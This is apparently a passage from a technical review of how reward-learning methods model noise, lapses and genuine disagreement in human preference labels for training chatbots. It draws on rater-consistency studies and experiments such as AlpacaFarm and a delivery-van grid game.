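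This caution makes sense when safety is one of the criteria. On a question of taste, it would penalize an answer just because people disagree about it. The width of the range also doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from different values or careless labelling.

A mixture of reward functions represents the different groups explicitly. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use

P(A chosen over B) = Σ πₖ(x) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)),

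where rₖ is the reward of group k and πₖ(x) is that group's share for prompt x. The first stage of training needs only ordinary labels. In the second, a small number of labels with extra context, such as a user's instructions, teach the system which rewards to use for whom.

Without rater identities or context, this model can fail to find groups that exist. If half of the raters have a reward r and the other half have −r, the pooled labels for every pair are distributed like fair coin flips, because σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1. With identities, the groups would be obvious after a few answers from each rater.

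Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward has a loss it cannot eliminate when groups differ. It can still fit the pooled labels well, since a reward gap of 0.41 matches a 60–40 split, but knowing the group helps predict an individual's choice. In two of their training datasets, the differences came from rating criteria, such as helpfulness, rather than from different people, and they removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed. Ordinary data may therefore contain less for the mixture to separate.

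*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary instead of the reward. Its loss averages σ(βΔ) over a distribution of β values, and the algorithm learns the shape of that distribution while training the chatbot. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points in overall alignment performance for one small language model, Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, the model also separated preferred from rejected answers more strongly when every demographic group counted equally.

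This method doesn't need rater identities or repeated questions, but it models only differences in the strength of preferences. Because β is always positive, the model gives every rater the same favourite and still treats the 40% who prefer B as mistaken. It can also fail to separate strength of preference from reliability. For example, if a tenth of the distribution of β is close to 0, the model is almost the same as a random-choice mixture with ε = 0.1.

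Personal reward models give each rater a separate reward. Barreto and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of shared features, wₕ · φ(answer), where wₕ contains person h's weights. The algorithm learns the features from many raters, then holds them fixed and fits only the weights for a new user. This requires a rater identity on every training label and a few preference labels from each new user.

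They tested it on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten labels from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Two large language models given the same ten labels did no better than chance. But the simulated raters never made mistakes, and real tastes may not resemble preferences for features like these. In a more realistic test, they used public reward models in place of people. The method matched or beat competing methods in most cases, after the researchers had removed pairs with little disagreement.

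Collecting more labels from the same raters can't substitute for adding more raters. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many labels each one gives. For a fixed total of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a newly sampled rater. But the algorithm also needs several labels per rater to learn individual weights, so a real dataset has to balance the number of raters against the number of labels from each. If people mostly agree, a personal model may just need more data to learn what a shared model would.

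### What happens when the wrong reading is applied

A model that treats disagreement as error can count a minority's preferences as support for the opposite. Suppose 60 raters always prefer one style of answer and 40 always prefer the other. Crowd-BT can fit these labels perfectly by giving the 40 an η of 0, which reverses their labels and makes support for the majority's style look unanimous. If the minority disagrees with the majority on only a fifth of the questions, it gets an η of around 0.8, and its labels lose influence even on questions where everyone agrees.

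This is reasonable for a task like judging reading difficulty, where Chen and colleagues had expert grades for comparison, but a choice between a gold and a silver necklace has no such standard.

Treating error as taste counts raters' mistakes as real preferences. Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models that rank a chatbot's possible answers and then vote. People can inspect and change the voting rule because it is explicit, unlike the Borda count that pooled training applies implicitly. The main version uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. New raters join the jury by answering a small set of questions, which keeps it up to date as values shift.

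The method fits every juror with β = 1. This matters little for a juror who is merely noisy, because a wrong β changes the scale of their fitted rewards but not the order. But a juror who answered at random also gets a reward model, with weights fitted to noise, and its vote counts as much as any other juror's.

A team could use questions with known answers to exclude careless raters, then keep the disagreements among the rest. But a rater who checks facts carefully may still skim two poems and pick one at random, which this method can't detect because the choice between poems has no known answer.

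## Fitting the models to human choices

Most comparisons that raters see can't show whether the Boltzmann model or the random-choice mixture describes them better. Suppose a rater follows the mixture with β = 1 and ε = 0.1. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, this rater picks the better option 70.8% of the time, and so does a pure Boltzmann rater with β = 0.885. The two differ only at other gaps:

| Reward gap | Errors, mixture | Errors, pure Boltzmann | Answers needed to tell them apart |
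|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% | no number is enough |
| 2 | 15.7% | 14.5% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 9.3% | 6.6% | 560 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 68 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.01% | 12 |

The last column shows roughly how many answers from the mixture rater are needed to make the mixture 20 times as probable as the Boltzmann model, if both start out equally probable.

These numbers assume that the analyst knows the reward gaps. If the gaps are unknown, a Boltzmann fit can account for random errors by underestimating the large gaps, as in the earlier examples. Ordinary preference data has unknown rewards and often just one label per pair. When an algorithm picks the pairs it is least sure about, the data also contains few easy pairs. A good test therefore needs people who judge by a reward that the researchers have set, and some pairs with very large gaps.

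### A delivery game with known rewards

Knox and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. Every other move cost $1 on plain road or $2 on brick. A coin on a square added $1, and a roadblock took away $1.

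Participants practised on small maps and drove two trips on the final one, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and removed many participants, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Their main question was what people look at when they compare clips. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, which they call regret. When moves have predictable results, as in this game,

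regret(clip) = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square. The regret model is a Boltzmann model in which the clip with less regret counts as the better one:

P(first chosen) = σ(β[regret(second) − regret(first)]).

Suppose one van drives two squares towards the destination on plain road and another drives two squares away from it. Both spend $2, so a rater who adds up rewards would be indifferent. But the first van's regret is 0 and the second's is 4, because the second has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

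If luck plays a part, the regret model uses the average result of each move instead of the actual one. Buying a lottery ticket then has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses. The model assumes that people prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome and that they can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when the rater knows little about the task. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to work out from most squares in their game, so they tested the model under somewhat unfavourable conditions.

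### What improved the predictions

Knox and colleagues used the true rewards and fitted only a scale factor, which plays the part of β. In ten-fold cross-validation, they fitted it to nine tenths of the answers, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every answer once. They then did the same with a random-choice rate fitted alongside it, starting the search from 1%, 10% and 50%. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

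| What raters are assumed to compare | Boltzmann | With a fitted random-choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (coin flips) | 0.693 | – |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| The three parts of regret, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The random-choice rate made no visible difference to the fit. The losses agree to three decimal places, so the total log-likelihood of the 1,812 answers changed by less than 1.8, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio below about six to one. Replacing summed reward with regret improved the total log-likelihood by about 85.

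That contrast probably overstates how much regret would matter in an ordinary dataset, because Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. Other results also support the finding, though. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when labels were few. Both models did well with many labels, but the researchers had collected about 300 of those labels purely to help the summed-reward model. Without them, it had produced driving worse than random moves.

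None of the models predicted individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.573 means that it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 56%. This is partly because the loss on a "same" answer is always at least 0.693.

In the most flexible model, the prospects at the start of a clip had only about half the weight that the regret model gives them. Everyone may have given them half weight, or some people may have ignored them while others gave them full weight. Harrison and Rutström (2009) address a similar problem in the economics of gambling in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, where they fit one likelihood in which two theories coexist, each with its own weight. The same approach could show whether the people who judged the drivers fell into two such groups.

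### The participants who were removed

The null result for random choice has a serious weakness, because Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of 93 of their 143 participants. They removed 58 people for failing a quiz on the rules, and another 35 who passed but at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. They took this preference as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn a reward from people who know the task.

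The filter is bad for measuring random answers because nobody who remained had made a mistake on the sheep pairs, which were probably the only pairs with a very large gap in regret. Three moves in the wrong direction on plain road cost $6, whereas a collision costs $50 and also forfeits whatever the van could still have earned, often around $40.

The flexible model's weights are about a third of a unit per dollar for rewards and future prospects, which puts a typical collision about 29 units below a harmless clip from the same square. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a person preferring the collision is less than one in a trillion, so one answer preferring the collision would add about 29 to the total loss. Under the mixture with a random-choice rate of just 1%, it would add at most 5.3. Lowering β would reduce the Boltzmann model's loss on that answer but worsen its predictions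 of the others. Keeping a few such answers would therefore probably have been enough to favour the mixture.

A modest rate of random choice would also produce about 35 exclusions. If each of the 85 people who passed the quiz saw ten sheep pairs and answered 10% of all questions by coin flip, about 40% of them would have chosen a collision at least once. The actual share was 41%. With 20 sheep pairs each, a rate of 5% would be enough. But the mistakes may not have been random, since some people may have misread the pictures or misunderstood the game in a way the quiz missed.

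The remaining answers would probably not have revealed random choices anyway. At a third of a unit per dollar, a $6 mistake is a gap of about 2 units, and telling the models apart at that gap takes thousands of answers. Even if the 50 remaining people had answered one question in ten at random, 1,812 answers might not have shown it. Fitting both models to all 85 people who passed the quiz would be a much better test.

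### Changing the raters instead of the model

Knox and colleagues suspected that training or a different interface could make people judge by either rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment, they showed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, which is possible only when the reward is known. In others, they used worked examples and feedback to teach people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question they asked.

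The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up rewards, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judgements of regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Answers fit the target better? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
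| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

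The researchers judged the last column from graphs, without a statistical test. Their tests for the fourth column compared individual answers, but each small group had nine or ten people, and one person's answers are unlikely to be independent. The p-values for training and wording are therefore probably too low.

Training worked well when people then judged clips from the game they had trained on. With a new game, training in regret no longer made a difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the group trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than the group trained in summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the summed-reward group's answers fitted summed reward after training.

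The learned reward got worse in only one case, when people were trained to add up rewards, even though the training made them do so more faithfully. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the summed-reward model, which remains even when raters follow the model more closely.

The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores lucky exits.

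These experiments support the earlier finding that untrained people lean towards regret, but the two teams overlap and used the same game. The experiments don't test the finding about random answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the Boltzmann model with a noiseless version, and they too removed inattentive participants. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a fitted random-choice rate.

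Regret matters less for ordinary chatbot ratings. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most language model training treats a response as a single decision, and the differences between the rater models then largely disappear. These differences would return if raters compared unfinished conversations or parts of a long task, where a response can look unimpressive but leave the user in a good position.

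### Lapses in perception experiments

Psychophysicists have studied random answers for much longer. They also have the advantage of controlling the strength of the stimulus, so they can include questions that an attentive person should almost never get wrong.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much one lapse can matter. In their example, an observer has answered 299 two-choice questions about a faint image, in six blocks of increasing difficulty or ease, and has made no mistakes in the easiest block. On the last question, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. The fitted curve describes how accuracy rises with the strength of the image, and its slope corresponds roughly to β:

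| Fit | Slope |
|---|---|
| Before the blink | 1.045 |
| After the blink, no lapses allowed | 0.560 |
| After the blink, lapse rate fitted | 1.062 |

A single wrong answer on an easy question nearly halved the slope, because a model without lapses can fit such a mistake only by making the whole curve shallower. The fitted lapse rate was 1.4%. Wichmann and Hill count only wrong answers as lapses, so this corresponds to a random-choice rate ε of 2.8%.

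Wichmann and Hill recommend fitting the lapse rate but limiting it to 6%, which is equivalent to an ε of 12%. Christiano and colleagues assumed an ε of 10%, which is within this limit. But the limit is based on what Wichmann and Hill expect of laboratory observers. They write that anyone who lapses more often needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". People who rate long texts for hours at home could well lapse more often.

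Fitting a lapse rate can still leave the other estimates biased. Wichmann and Hill reported that it left them essentially unbiased, but Prins tried to reproduce this in 2012 and found systematic errors in both the threshold and the slope. The errors were especially large when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting such curves, a common cause is having too few very easy questions, which leaves almost no information about the lapse rate in the data. Reward-learning algorithms that ask only about uncertain pairs would have the same problem.

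Many researchers set the lapse rate in advance instead of estimating it. *Fitting the psychometric function* says they usually set it to zero or a small constant, and notes that they often don't check such defaults. Researchers were fixing the rate long before Christiano and colleagues did.

A constant error rate also doesn't show that people were inattentive. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* studied rats that made decisions from sights and sounds. Changing the size or probability of the reward for one action changed only the lapses involving that action, whereas simple inattention should have affected both actions. The paper proposes that the rats sometimes tried an action that looked worse to learn about its reward.

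*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports a similar pattern in two monkeys. The monkeys lapsed more in sessions where their last reward had a stronger influence on their next choice (a correlation of 0.49 across 89 sessions). This is evidence that fatigue didn't cause the lapses, since tired monkeys should have learned little in the sessions where they lapsed often. It doesn't establish that the monkeys were exploring on purpose, because an animal that overreacts to its last reward will sometimes abandon the better option, which would also look like a lapse.

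Exploration is probably a minor cause of errors in text ratings, because raters don't usually learn after each answer whether it was right. It could matter more if a company pays raters for agreeing with others and tells them when they do. Some raters might then try different answers to see which ones get paid, and ε would depend on the payment scheme as well as the rater's attention.

### Errors in choices between gambles

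Choices between gambles are closer to text ratings in that the researcher doesn't know how much each option is worth to the person. When experimenters repeat a pair of gambles, many participants switch their choice, sometimes within minutes and with no change in their circumstances.

In 1994, two teams of economists modeled the errors people make when choosing between gambles. David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed that people choose wrongly with the same probability on every question. John Hey and Chris Orme added normally distributed noise to the difference in value between the gambles, so errors are more common when the gambles are close in value. Economists call this Fechner noise, and it is the probit counterpart of the Boltzmann model.

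Hey and Orme could compare theories separately for each person because they collected 200 choices from each participant in one treatment, as Harrison and Rutström describe. Even 200 choices would give only a rough estimate of one person's random-choice rate, ε. If every question were so easy that the person made mistakes only when choosing by coin flip, the estimate of a true ε of 10% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

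*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared constant errors, Fechner noise and random preference. In the random preference model, a person's taste for risk varies from one question to the next, but they always choose without error according to their taste at the time. The experiment had two samples of 46 people, and each person made 90 choices.

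The best model combined random preference with trembles, or coin-flip answers, which became less frequent as people gained experience. This supports adding random choices to a noise model, but not specifically to the Boltzmann model. Random preference needs trembles because, without them, it predicts that people never choose a gamble that is worse than the other in some respect and better in none, whatever their taste for risk that day. Even one such choice would refute it. Fechner noise already allows these mistakes, particularly when the difference between the gambles is small.

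The estimated ε is fairly low in the lottery experiments described earlier, at most about 3%. But lotteries are short, and people can sometimes see which is better at a glance. A rater who reads two long answers has more opportunities to lose concentration.

### Carrying the tests over to texts

Researchers can test random-preference and Boltzmann models against each other on text without knowing the reward. Suppose a rater sees two copies of the same good answer, one with a spelling mistake. The difference in reward is tiny, so a Boltzmann model fitted to ordinary pairs predicts choices close to 50/50. A random-preference rater would choose the clean copy every time, apart from lapses, because no change of taste makes the mistake attractive. If raters chose the clean copy 95% of the time, that would be evidence that their error rate depends on more than the size of the reward gap.

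Measuring ε, the share of answers chosen by coin flip, requires the text equivalent of catch trials, such as a relevant answer paired with one written for another question. Two copies of a text that differ by one wrong letter would not measure ε cleanly, because a rater can read both carefully and still miss the error. If coin flips are the only cause of errors on the catch trials, about 475 trials would estimate an ε of 10% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. That number is practical for a group of raters together, but far too many for each individual.

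The test questions also need to look like the rest of the work, since raters who recognize a test may pay more attention. The team has to calculate the error rate before it removes the raters who fail. Otherwise, as with the sheep, the easy questions will show almost no errors because the raters who made them are gone.

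## How consistent raters of language models are

Researchers who collect choices between chatbot answers don't know the true rewards, so they usually judge raters by how often the raters agree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to pick the better of two answers to instructions such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". They tested 34 people on 25 pairs where most of the researchers had picked the same answer, and hired the 16 who matched those picks most often. Even after this screening, a rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random picks.

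A more recent figure is somewhat higher. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Studies often convert such rates into kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

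With chance agreement at 50%, an agreement rate of 71.4% corresponds to a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but only 0.35 for reports on the arts, where taste presumably matters more.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern close calls. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. After the person who agreed least with the others was dropped, the remaining five agreed moderately (0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference. When two raters both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68.

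Raters in AlpacaFarm could not mark a tie. They could call an answer "slightly better", and did so about 18% of the time, but Dubois and colleagues treated these labels as ordinary preferences in training. A pair that a rater would have called a tie therefore enters the dataset with a nearly random label.

A model trained on the labels in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* could exceed the 71.4% agreement rate between experts, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit on accuracy. Suppose each expert independently picks the wrong report 17% of the time, which would produce about that agreement rate. A model that always picked the right report would then match a single expert's label 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. More generally, always predicting the most popular answer matches a random rater at least as often as another random rater does. The paper's own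 model, at 65.7%, may therefore have more than 5.7 points of room to improve.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Suppose two raters agree on 66% of pairs. If each independently gives the wrong label with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.66,

which gives a flip rate of about 22%, or a random-choice rate of 43%. AlpacaFarm's 66% implies more flips, about 26%, because a majority of three is right more often than a single rater.

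Flips are only one way to get this figure:

| Explanation | What produces 66% agreement | Same person, same pair again |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Every label is wrong 22% of the time | 66% agreement on every pair |
| Boltzmann choice | 68% of pairs are toss-ups and the rest are obvious | 50% on toss-ups, 100% on obvious pairs |
| Different tastes | On every pair, 78% of people firmly prefer one answer | 100% on every pair |

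Adding a third rater doesn't help tell whether disagreement comes from toss-ups, random flips or different tastes. With two options, the pairwise agreement rate determines how often three raters are unanimous, which is 49% of pairs in every row of the table. Five raters would be unanimous on 36% of pairs if the disagreement came from toss-ups, and on 29% if it came from random flips or different tastes. Five labels per pair could therefore reveal toss-ups, but the totals wouldn't distinguish random flips from different tastes.

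Repeated labels from the same person separate those two, but telling random flips from Boltzmann choice also requires knowing which pairs are close in reward.

### Asking the same person again

In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier, people preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had called that answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29 cases) when they had called it "slightly better". Boltzmann choice, unlike uniform flips, predicts this kind of difference.

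The evidence is weak, though. With so few cases, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A slight preference is also only one step from "about the same" on the five-point scale, so small changes of mind would lower that rate even if no rater reversed their choice. The researchers cautiously tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

If nobody had moved to a tie, raters agreeing with themselves 68% of the time would correspond to a flip rate of 20%, close to the 22% implied by two people agreeing 66% of the time. Raters on one task disagreed with their own earlier choices about as often as raters on other tasks disagree with each other. This suggests that error or indecision, rather than taste, may cause much of the disagreement between raters. A proper test would need both figures from the same people and the same pairs.

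*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much steadier raters. People rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in the opposite order. Every repeat was within one point of the original score. Different people's scores for overall similarity correlated at only 0.47, so the disagreement came mostly from people consistently applying different standards. Judging similarity is probably easier than deciding which answer is better, and on a preference scale a one-point change would be enough to turn a slight preference into a tie.

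Averages over many raters can be stable even when individual labels are not, because random errors largely cancel. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. Preferences estimated separately from random halves of the labels had a reliability of about 0.97. High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that most raters share, since that bias would appear in both halves.

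### Scores with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. Few of the items were exact repeats, so the researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

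Both percentages include differences that may be legitimate. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65, and different answers can deserve different scores. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In the paper's robustness check, which applied the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

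The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores within four of them. For instance, they thought asking what personal details a school records about its pupils was more harmful than asking how it records grades. About 106 of the 240 differences went in the expected direction.

The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, provide better evidence. On these, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One request to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80, while a reworded version averaged 65. A shift that large suggests that the wording moved many people's scores in the same direction, which random errors would not do.

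Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM where someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. They classified them as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | The same greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
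| Measurement failure | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how many ratings in PRISM lack a preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference on the subject. That approach made it almost automatic that they would put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first category. A distracted person with a real preference could have given the same scores.

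Scores may also make raters' comparisons seem less consistent than they are. Someone who scores generously on Monday and harshly on Tuesday could still prefer the same answer from a pair on both days.

### Why less consistent people gave lower harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who were less consistent, by their measure, saw less harm. They divided the variance of each person's scores on each type of harm in PluriHarms by the average variance of random sets of that person's scores. People with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, gave scores 13 points higher on average than the others. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common judgement.

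Symmetric noise wouldn't produce this gap, but stable opinions could. The measure compares scores for different prompts about the same type of harm, not repeated scores for one prompt. A rater who considers some privacy prompts harmful and others harmless therefore gets a high ratio, even if they would give the same scores next week, while a rater who scores every privacy prompt close to 100 gets a low ratio and a high average.

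Random answers could produce the gap too, because scores drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 average 50. If careful people average 76 and a careless group answers half of the questions at random, the careless group averages 63. Applied to scores, the random-choice mixture predicts lower averages for careless people whenever careful people average above 50.

Whether to remove these raters depends partly on why they appear inconsistent. If they are drawing distinctions between prompts, removing them would discard useful information. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the people changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

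### Could a richer noise model absorb the pattern?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models exist for handling these inconsistencies, such as those that give each rater and each item its own parameters, but argue that these models blur important differences. A team should discard an answer with no preference behind it, ask a better question if people form their preferences on the spot, and keep disagreement that reflects people's values.

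For comparisons, the ordinary Boltzmann model handles one of these cases well. If raters have no preference between two answers and choose at random, the labels split evenly and the fitted reward gap is zero, which is reasonable. The objection is stronger when something irrelevant, such as wording, pushes raters who have no preference toward one answer. The labels then produce a reward gap, and adding parameters to the noise model can't show whether that gap is a preference or a side effect of the question. As with the biases that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

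The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. To measure individual consistency, they suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify raters who answer almost at random, but not to rank the rest.

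### Fatigue, attention checks and the rater's state

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines why agreement declines during a long labelling project. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%.

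The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer as the work went on, from an average of about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increase for two of the three. A rater working on autopilot in this way repeats labels out of habit rather than choosing at random, although a different mix of tweets in the later batches could also have lengthened the runs. Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off.

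Fatigue may not be the main cause of the decline. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Near-perfect agreement is surprising when the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The students were supposed to work independently, but some may have sat together and talked. Later batches were more spread out in time, so part of the decline could reflect fewer shared sessions. The study had only three raters and didn't involve preferences, so its figures are weak evidence of how fast people comparing chatbot answers get tired.

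Attention checks remove some careless raters, but those who remain can still disagree widely. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of images and included five plainly harmless ones as checks. Someone who marked every image as harmless would pass all five, so the researchers reviewed anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times. After they excluded low-quality raters, agreement was still only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

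Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress at work could change what raters prefer, and that people under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of labels came from raters in such a state, and that state made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split would become 53% to 47% in its favour. The Boltzmann fit would then give the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. Under a policy-training penalty of strength 0.1, this advantage would multiply the odds of the chatbot giving that answer by 3.3.

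As with other biases, more labels would not remove the shift. Shared conditions could also correlate raters' errors, so extra raters would add less information. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no measurements of preference raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. The most direct test it proposes is to check whether raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content, but only the companies collecting the labels have the necessary records.

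### Matching human noise in a simulation

Dubois and colleagues tested how noisy simulated raters must be to affect training the way human raters do. They looked for over-optimization, in which raising the learned reward improves the answers at first and then makes them worse. One way to raise the reward is to have a chatbot write many answers to each instruction and keep the one that scores highest. As the number of answers grows, the one kept is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

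One simulated rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt and no deliberate randomness. It agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as a human rater did. The alternative was a group of 13 simulated raters built from three language models with different prompts. The researchers replaced half of this group's labels with coin flips, a random-choice rate of 50%, which flipped 25% of the labels.

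They also measured how often each kind of rater disagreed with the majority of three labels from the same source:

| Source of labels | Disagreement with own majority | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 35% | yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | yes |
| 13 simulated raters, no flips | 26% | no |
| One GPT-4 rater | 10% | no |

With the single GPT-4 rater, picking the best of 1,024 answers seemed much better than ordinary policy training, but this was not true with human labels. Randomly flipping some of that rater's labels seemed to produce over-optimization even without the other 12 raters. Random errors therefore mattered more in this test than variety among raters.

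The results support the view that human labels contain substantial noise. The raters who judged the trained chatbots came from the same pool as those who labelled the training pairs. They chose longer answers 62% of the time, but since both sets of judgements share this preference, it can't easily explain why answers got worse by the raters' own standards.

The test doesn't measure the human error rate, however. Dubois and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization; 17.5% did not. Combined with the disagreement among the 13 simulated raters, these flips give an overall flip rate of about 35%, well above the roughly 26% that fits the human labels. Human disagreement falls between that of a simulated group that showed over-optimization and one that didn't, so uniform flips at the human rate might not have produced over-optimization.

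The experiment also doesn't show what form the noise takes, because the researchers added only uniform flips. Raters who make most of their mistakes on close pairs could disagree just as often, but the researchers didn't simulate such raters at the same overall error rate.

Training on human labels also produced a better chatbot than training on the noisy simulated ones. When people compared each chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the chatbot trained on human labels won 55% of the time. The one trained on noisy simulated labels won 43%, about the same as before training, and the one trained on the single GPT-4 rater's labels won 50%. Human labels probably did better partly because they reflect human tastes better than GPT-4's do. The result would also make sense if people made fewer errors than the simulated raters, or made them mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label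 does little harm.
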